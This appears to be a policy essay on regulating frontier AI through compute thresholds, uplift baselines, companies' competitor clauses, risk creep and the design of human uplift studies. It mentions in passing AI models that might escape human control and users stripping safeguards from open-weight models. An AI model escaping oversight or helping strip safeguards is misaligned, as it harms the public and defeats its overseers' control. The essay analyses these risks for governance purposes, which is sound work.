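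Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft would move any larger cluster into a monitored facility, so a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. The prohibition would have applied to some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but people could keep using them. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, the agreement's technical body could also test new models and use the results to update the thresholds.

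Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. Above it, public bodies would test each model during development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused. Compute is only an "initial filter" for picking out models to examine more closely.

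The proposed thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Existing laws tend to set their thresholds at the top of that range or above it. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, although a developer can rebut the presumption. California's law starts at 10²⁶.

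The main objection to any such number is that it goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 every year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a run that the MIRI draft now prohibits would not have to be reported. At the fast end, this would happen in about 14 months. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers pretraining loss a much better guide than compute alone.

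Small training runs may be improving more slowly than the usual estimates imply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small runs and more in large ones. Low thresholds might therefore last longer, although Patel and Han's largest runs used only a thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's rules begin.

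In response, MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient training as well, which would make the agreement much more intrusive. The head of the technical body could also change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to avoid a threshold. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that for small models it typically works better than reinforcement learning and costs much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep capable models below a threshold. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that if the leading companies slow down, their rivals will have only weaker models to copy. That is true of future models, but developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by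 mid-2025, by MIRI's count, and anyone can download many of them.

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then take only 10²⁴. No existing legal threshold counts that extra compute.

As thresholds fall, inspectors have to find smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft covers any cluster of more than 16, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

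*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, rather than setting a fixed threshold. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Better algorithms would not make the limit obsolete, but auditors would have to tell capabilities research from other work.

Advocates of uplift reply that compute measures what went into a model and reveals little about what people can do with it. A model trained mainly on virology and one trained mainly on poetry could use the same amount of compute and be placed in the same tier. Maldonado also points out that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules. These are serious defects in a weapons treaty, which has to distinguish between hazards. They matter less to MIRI, which wants to stop general progress towards superintelligence.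 Even for weapons, governments could use compute to decide which models need testing and uplift to decide their tier. But an uplift study requires a trained model, so governments can't use one to identify a dangerous model before it is trained.

### What evidence would change minds

People who rank by total danger could accept each developer assessing only the risk its own models add, if those risks proved small and independent of one another. But if model after model passed its own assessment while AI-assisted attacks kept increasing, supporters of uplift should abandon that approach.

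Researchers could settle the argument over tests by evaluating a series of models with both a test and a human uplift study. If participants did better whenever the scores rose, there would be little reason to keep paying for uplift studies. If the scores rose and participants gained nothing, supporters of raw capability would have to treat a high score as a reason to study a model further, not to restrict it.

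A single clearly dangerous model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would show that MIRI's lowest compute threshold had failed. If substantial uplift kept appearing only above a certain amount of compute, advocates of ranking by uplift could use compute as an easy first check. Evidence about what amateurs can do with a chatbot would probably not persuade MIRI to relax its limits. Before doing so, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for, among other things, a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

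## Uplift compared with what: fixed and moving baselines

Krueger's warning that a baseline updated with every release could hide a rising risk applies to only some baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London nonprofit GovAI, describes four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Evaluators could also compare access to a new model with access to no tools at all, or to the best open-weight model.

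In this invented example, novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with a new model.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| The internet of 2021 | 3% | 7 | 3.3 |
| The best open-weight model | 7% | 3 | 1.4 |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 2 | 1.25 |
| A competitor's model | 9% | 1 | 1.1 |

If a treaty's top tier began at "threefold uplift", this model would be in that tier under only the first two of the five baselines. Comparing AI users with people who have no tools makes almost any model look dangerous, but a real attacker would at least use a search engine.

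*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, so it stays the same as new models come out. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which type they meant.

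A baseline defined by year can still be ambiguous. Alaga and Chen give "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Williams and colleagues mention a baseline that consists of the models available that year. Two evaluators could therefore both use a "2023 baseline" when only one of them includes GPT-4. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if the baseline includes current AI, it is unclear whether a company should count its own earlier models or only those of its competitors.

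### Baselines in company policies and laws

Existing policies and laws use both types, sometimes in the same document.

| Text | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, High, self-improving AI | OpenAI's researchers as of 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, Tier 1, CBRN | Public information or search engines, with no date | Yes |
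| Anthropic's 2024 policy, first assessment of a model | Online resources of 2023 | No |
| Microsoft's 2025 policy | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Public information from sources other than foundation models | With the web, but not with AI models |

OpenAI's 2021 date predates the release of ChatGPT. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps that date, but only for Tier 2. The comparison for Tier 1 has no date, and search engines now include AI. A model could therefore fit both tiers if it offered little beyond a 2026 search engine but still gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021.

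The 2021 date may not last. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. But by August the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed years as the baseline for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic tests whether AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with 2018 to 2024. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether a model delivers a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A baseline that moved every year would be nearly useless here. If progress sped up by 20% a year, the pace would double in four years, but no year would be twice as fast as the one before.

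SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, sets an unusual baseline by leaving out of its definition of catastrophic risk any risks from information that is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). An answer therefore counts as public if a website gives it, but not if the only other source is an open-weight model. Because people post AI-written text on websites, a developer could argue that something a chatbot worked out last year is now public information. The exclusion covers only information, however, and a model that works out why a particular experiment failed may give help that no web page contains.

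Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to comply with the EU AI Act. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets a developer consider open models when deciding how well to secure its own model, but they find it less clear whether a developer may do the same for safety measures. Such ambiguities can spread from company policies into law. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

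### When a competitor is less careful

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six, openly or by implication, compared their models with competitors' models. Such a comparison could let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is. OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide how dangerous a model is in biology, but may use a moving one to decide what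 safeguards the model needs.

Anthropic's clause became broader over time. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

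Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept the option of weaker security for a model if it is no more capable than public models that also have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a lower score on risk tolerance because the new version let it justify releasing a model by comparison with competitors.

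Meta's 2025 policy reserved its critical level for a model without which a catastrophic scenario would not occur. Read literally, this definition has the strange consequence that if two companies released equally capable models, neither would be critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Microsoft and Amazon were less explicit, but Microsoft counted open-weight models among existing tools, and Amazon may have done the same with other companies' models.

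Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026. Previously, as Williams and Freund explain, the company planned strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that assesses both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

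Williams and Freund think this is better than keeping the old promises and using the old clause to escape them, which would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Three things a company would have to show

The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible enough. Safeguards take time and money, and one company's safeguards may protect nobody if attackers can already use an equally capable model without them. But a company that wants to lower its safeguards for this reason has to show three things, and Williams and colleagues explain why each is hard to show.

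1. **The other model is dangerous enough.** Companies find this difficult to determine even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. What a competitor publishes about its model may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from tests that are not comparable.
2. **The other model's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot detect all of them by watching how a model behaves. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.
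3. **Lowering safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.** The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and which safeguards it can weaken and by how much.

For misuse, the third claim holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. Some attackers may use the best-known chatbot even if a more dangerous one is available.

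The claim is even weaker for other kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, regardless of what competitors do. Each additional model that might escape human control also adds its own risk.

These objections are strongest when the competitor's model is closed. If it is open-weight, anyone can test it directly and users can remove many of its safeguards, so the first two claims are much easier to check. The third remains uncertain, because someone used to a closed chatbot may find an open model harder to run.

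Courts may not accept marginal reasoning either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who fell ill after breathing asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. An AI company could be in a similar position, especially if it had recognized a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none.

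### How small increases add up

Even if every comparison is accurate, a moving baseline can allow the total risk to grow. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Suppose a regulator permits any model that is no more than 1.2 times as risky as the previous one, and each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the last. If the risk at the start is R₀, then after n releases it is

R₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

All ten releases pass, because 1.1 is less than 1.2. But together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). With a release every two months, this would take 20 months. If every developer used the full allowance of 1.2, the risk would reach 6.2 times its starting level. A limit of 1.2 times the starting risk would have stopped the second release, which takes the risk to 1.21 times its starting level.

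Part of the problem is that percentages don't show the absolute size of each increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the first release adds 0.1 × R₀ and the tenth adds 0.24 × R₀, although each is a 10% increase. An absolute limit on each step would help only a little. If each release could add at most 0.2 × R₀, the first eight would pass, and together they would more than double the risk.

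A moving baseline can be designed so that small increases in risk don't accumulate. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline changes as technology improves, but the rule never allows an increase in risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already handle may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are under strict oversight.

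Applied to AI, GAMAB would allow developers to release more capable models only if safeguards improved enough to cancel out the added danger. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder commitment, under which each developer would keep its safety standards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. That might prevent a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for all, but it would not prevent risk creep, because a more capable model with equally strong safeguards is still more dangerous.

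*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against including the risk from models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline, because each company could then justify being reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

### When a moving baseline makes sense

A fixed baseline can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and 3% would succeed with the tools of 2021, 9% with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 10% with a new closed model. Compared with 2021, the closed model adds 70 successful attacks. But if the attackers can easily switch to the open model, restricting the closed one prevents only 10, so a regulator who looked only at the fixed baseline would overestimate the benefit by a factor of seven.

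The Frontier Model Forum raises other objections to a fixed standard. Such a standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with fewer safeguards, and companies might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment had become cheaper since 2021, a simple comparison with that year would attribute some of the resulting danger to AI.

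How long restrictions on closed models stay effective depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

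If those gaps persist, restricting a new capability only in closed models would delay its spread by roughly three to seven months. That could still be worth doing because software companies can fix many flaws in half a year, although preparing for a new disease would probably take longer. The gaps are only a rough guide to uplift. A model that catches up on general benchmarks may still be behind on a particular dangerous task, and not every attacker has the hardware or skill to run a large open model.

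Governments can also influence the moving baseline. For example, a treaty could forbid the release of an open-weight model if nobody has downloaded it yet.

Reporting both figures therefore makes sense. The fixed baseline measures how much AI has added to the danger since a given year, which is the measure needed to rank capabilities. The moving baseline gives a better estimate of what restricting a particular model would achieve. For the model in the first table, an evaluator would report 7 points of uplift over the internet of 2021 and 3 points over the best open-weight model.

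Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which type of baseline they use and to be more open about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the total risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort, but reducing the total risk is much harder because no single developer controls it.

The second figure needs regular updating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or release. A major release by another developer is an equally good reason to repeat the comparison.

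### Why a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure

Even if a treaty sets its baseline at 2021, researchers cannot recreate the internet of that year. Search engines now show AI-written answers, many websites contain AI-written text, and some pages from 2021 have changed or disappeared. Researchers can block chatbots during a study, with varying success, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from them. Together, these differences tend to make a present-day control group more capable than it would have been in 2021, so a study that treats the group as a pre-AI baseline will probably underestimate how much AI has added.

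Historical records offer another way to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without large language models. Its method breaks an attack scenario into parameters and estimates each from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. At least one expert in the field then reviews the whole scenario. The method should work best for common crimes such as cyberattacks, where there are many incidents to count. Biological attacks are much rarer, and there is no earlier record of AI escaping human control.

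Evaluators could also build a fixed comparison out of moving ones, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into a long-term index. They would test each new model against the previous one and multiply the ratios. In the example of the ten releases, multiplying ten ratios of 1.1 would show that the risk had risen to 2.6 times its starting level, even though nobody had tested the last model against the first. But the errors would multiply too. If every ratio came out 10% too low, the evaluators would record 0.99 each time and conclude that the risk had fallen by about a tenth. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a margin of error far larger than 10%.

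## How uplift studies are designed and what weakens them

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was carefully planned and the largest of its kind, but it still had a wide margin of error. Part of the difficulty is that AI products change quickly and participants can use them free at home. A government that ranked AI capabilities by uplift would rely on such studies, whose results depend heavily on choices researchers make before testing begins.

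### Building a study

Researchers start with a threat model. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, gave participants about a page on an imaginary attacker's life and motives. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a lone person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, the attacker was a smuggler with $75,000. Readers can infer little from these scenarios about what a state laboratory could do.

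Researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack, so they need a substitute task. Gupta and colleagues asked for written plans, so their graders could only estimate whether a plan would work. Zhang and colleagues set problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Hong and colleagues had people work in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. These participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

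*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot study with ten employees, lists the qualities of a good task. Above all, the task must be safe even when people make mistakes. It should also be so hard that almost nobody can do it without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for uplift. It should resemble what the attacker would do, and it should have several parts, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. Scores should be based on measurements, not opinions. The pilot's own task was too easy, because most people managed it without AI, though staff helped those who got stuck. Finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic could take an immense amount of piloting, so the researchers suggest making an ordinary task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

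Most misuse studies look for novices, but they define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Gupta and colleagues required participants in their chemical and biological scenarios to have taken at least one college-level course in the subject, and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in it. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants.

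Researchers can be tempted to override random assignment and put a promising participant in a particular group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign participants and hid the assignments from nearly all the staff.

Gupta and colleagues added a third group to the usual two. Its members wrote a plan without the model, then revised it the next day with the model's help. This let the team measure how much the model helps people improve a plan as well as write one from scratch. The measure of improvement is weaker because nobody spent a second day revising without the model, and another day's work might have made the plans better anyway. The team partly solved this problem by confirming uplift only if it appeared on both measures.

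Researchers also decide which tools each group may use and whether to teach people to use AI. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group several leading models with their safety filters switched off. Access to several models can improve performance, because people can use one model to check another's work, but it makes the study less useful for judging any single model. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in AI use before being randomly assigned to a group. If only the AI group had been trained, the training itself might have taught them something useful for the tasks.

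Participants know whether they have AI, but the people grading their work don't have to. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators collect samples, and the team mixed the samples from both groups before testing them. Gupta and colleagues sent each plan to at least two technical specialists and two specialists in how attackers operate, and brought in another specialist if the scores were far apart.

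Finally, researchers should publicly register their analysis plan before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several analyses and report the one they liked best. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. On one task, the AI group did significantly better among the remaining 128 people but not among all 153. The team reported both results and treated the one for all 153 as the main result. It also lowered the passing mark for another task after the trial had ended, which would look suspicious if the researchers had known who was in which group.

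Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance with a numerical threshold, which company policies rarely include. The difference had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scale. On a 0 to 100% scale for the chance of success, a rise from 1% to 8% would not count, although it is an eightfold increase.

### Red teaming and proxy tests

In red teaming, experts try to get a model to do something dangerous. If they succeed, they have shown that it can be done. But without a comparison group, they can't tell how much the model contributed, and a novice might not have thought to ask the same questions. Researchers can add a comparison group to red teaming. According to Gupta and colleagues, the research organization RAND randomly assigned 15 red teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model.

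Proxy tests, such as sets of exam questions, test a model without a user. METR (2026) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That result left open whether a novice could use o3 to do laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' study and Bean and colleagues' medical study, models working alone often scored higher than people using them. A study with novices can therefore understate what more skilled users could get from a model.

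The Los Alamos team proposes to run one or more large studies, possibly through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people. Researchers would then build tests around those points that they could repeat on every new model. The tests would be more relevant as a result, but researchers would have to check from time to time that higher scores still corresponded to better human performance.

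### Nine problems that practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of uplift studies for an interview, and 16 agreed. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of which were randomized trials. Of the 16 studies, six were about biology, and seven were about how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that companies run into in their own unpublished studies.

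Paskov and colleagues found nine problems, and judged how far each is peculiar to language models.

| Problem | Is it peculiar to language models? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task covers only some ways of doing harm | No, but they make it worse | Shared libraries of tasks |
| It is unclear what the control group should have | Partly: the usual remedies fall short | Agreed conditions for control groups |
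| The right participants are hard to recruit | No, but they make it worse | Studies of staged product launches |
| Skill with AI varies between people and over time | Partly: the usual remedies fall short | Training, and balancing the groups by experience |
| The model changes during the study | Yes | Fixed versions of models |
| AI's help reaches the control group | Partly: the usual remedies fall short | Monitoring and separation |
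| Participants know whether they have AI | Partly: the usual remedies fall short | Blinded graders and later statistical checks |
| Reports leave out important details | No, but they make it worse | Advisory boards and restricted access |
| Results may not hold for other models or later years | No, but they make it worse | Several studies with different designs |

### Whether the task represents the threat

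One interviewee running a cybersecurity study worried that its practice networks did not resemble real ones. If they didn't, any uplift the study found would be of little interest. Another pointed out that researchers have to limit which routes to an attack they study, so AI may still help on other routes even if it gives no uplift on the one they choose.

Researchers also have to choose between studying a whole route and examining one step closely. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who completed every task might have failed outside the study. But a real attacker might have had more than the study's eight weeks.

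Shared task libraries would let researchers split the work of designing good tasks and make their studies easier to compare. But a bad task would spoil many studies instead of one. Developers might also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or not, and tasks that closely resemble an attack may be too dangerous to publish.

### Whether the comparison is clean

The problem most specific to language models is that the model can change during the study. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can update a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without telling anyone. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to answer, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

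When a model changes during a trial, the damage depends on whether all participants switch together. If some have the old version while others have the new one, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. If everyone switches together, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing series of models. Hong and colleagues chose to add models as companies released them. Participants got a new OpenAI model about two weeks before the end and a new Anthropic model only four days before. The trial therefore measured the help available over one summer, and its results cannot be broken down by model.

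Developers could solve much of this by keeping a fixed version of a model available to researchers throughout a study. But researchers would depend on the developers' cooperation, and the study could be out of date before it was finished.

Control groups can also get hold of the treatment. In a drug trial they usually can't obtain the drug, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot after hours. Suppose that AI raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, and that one in five members of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control group's success rate will then be

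0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

The measured difference falls from 15 percentage points to 12, and the risk ratio from 4 to 2.5. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, and others may have used it without admitting it. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

To deal with cheating, interviewees suggested restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and an "amnesty" at the end when participants can confess without penalty. Payment is harder to get right, because a bonus for success gives people some of the motivation a real attacker would have but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Long, realistic studies are the hardest to police.

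Even without cheating, people who know they have AI may try harder, or may trust it too much. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a small trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, acknowledges that its participants may have had these biases. The team published detailed logs of their work so that others could check it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features disabled. This removes differences in layout, but participants can still tell that they don't have AI.

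Whether participants' expectations about AI are a flaw in a study depends on what researchers want to measure. A real attacker would also know they were using a chatbot, so if confidence in AI makes people persist for longer, that is part of the danger. Expectations are a flaw when researchers want to compare two models, because one may have a better reputation.

### Whether the result generalises

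Studies can't recruit terrorists, so researchers use students, professionals or their own colleagues, whose skills and motives differ from an attacker's. Cost can also restrict who takes part. One interviewee tested law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to study real users during staged product launches, because some people then get the product earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. This could work well for office software but would be of little use for weapons, since nobody could observe the outcome that matters.

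Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, even though a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. But heavier users did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI today and how well they would use a newly launched model after a few years of practice. Researchers usually measure how well people use AI today, but a decision to release a model depends on how well people could use it after practice, especially if they can download and keep it.

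Training narrows the gap, though four hours may not do much. Researchers can also record each person's experience and use it to balance the groups. To measure the worst case, they can recruit people who are already good with AI and switch off the model's safeguards. Those people may be able to do far more than most people could with the public version.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a perfectly clean study can be too small. The standard calculation starts with two choices. A two-sided 5% test will wrongly report a difference one time in 20 when AI makes none, and a study with 80% power will detect a real difference of a given size four times in five. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

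n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

A trial would therefore need about 860 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. To detect a rise from 5% to 20%, it would need only about 144 people (72 per group). The last column of the table below uses a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI.

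| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 | 123 |

Few studies are that large. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a 5% success rate without AI, a study would have 80% power only if AI raised the rate to about 23%.

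Planning is also difficult because nobody knows the success rates beforehand. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. But only about 6% of participants completed them. The team later calculated that its trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

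A small trial that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed real uplift, and it should not move a model into a lower tier. To show that a model is safe, a developer has to rule out uplift above some limit, which also takes a large trial. If AI made no difference to a 5% success rate, a trial would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points or more.

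Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each person gets, rather than only whether they finish. Hong and colleagues also did this, dividing four of their tasks into 22 steps. But an attacker who completes 20 of 22 steps may still achieve nothing.

### Testing a hypothesis or watching people work

The Los Alamos team goes further, arguing that people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation that formal tests of whether uplift occurred make no sense. It says researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, including their mistakes and where they get stuck. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A trial that recorded only success or failure would have missed this. The team thinks such observations could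 also suggest safeguards, such as having models refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment.

The team still prefers larger studies. Its rule of thumb is that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average, so the study gets a similar number of chances to see a success. But it would miss what an attacker learns from repeated failures, because each participant tries only once.

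*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite view. Its 33 guidelines include registering the study in advance, choosing a single main outcome, calculating the necessary sample size and tracking who actually used AI. The paper justifies the 0.5% test by arguing that false findings in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends collecting chat logs and interviewing participants, so researchers who follow it would still observe people at work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

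The guidelines are more useful for ranking capabilities. The Los Alamos team assumes that regulators don't currently need a clear yes or no, but they would need one for a tier that carries legal duties. Researchers can learn why a model helps people by observing them, but with ten participants they can't distinguish a twofold effect from a fivefold one.

The 0.5% test is harder to defend in this setting. It protects against false alarms, but it also makes researchers more likely to miss a real danger unless they recruit about 70% more people. That could be the worse mistake if the danger is a weapon. *Principles and Guidelines* does advise researchers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree and to report the size of the effect with its margin of error. A regulator could then decide how much uncertainty to accept for each hazard.

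### Reporting and secrecy

Outsiders can judge a study only if they know how the researchers ran it. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that company reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. They should give a sample question, describe the grading, and name the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active. They should also compare the model's score with that of human experts or explain why they haven't. The last criteria cover how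 the developer interpreted the results, including what would have changed its conclusions, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed.

A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues consider anything short of full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny. According to Gupta and colleagues, no company's report has met the standard. Full marks would show that a company had described its tests well, but not that the tests were good.

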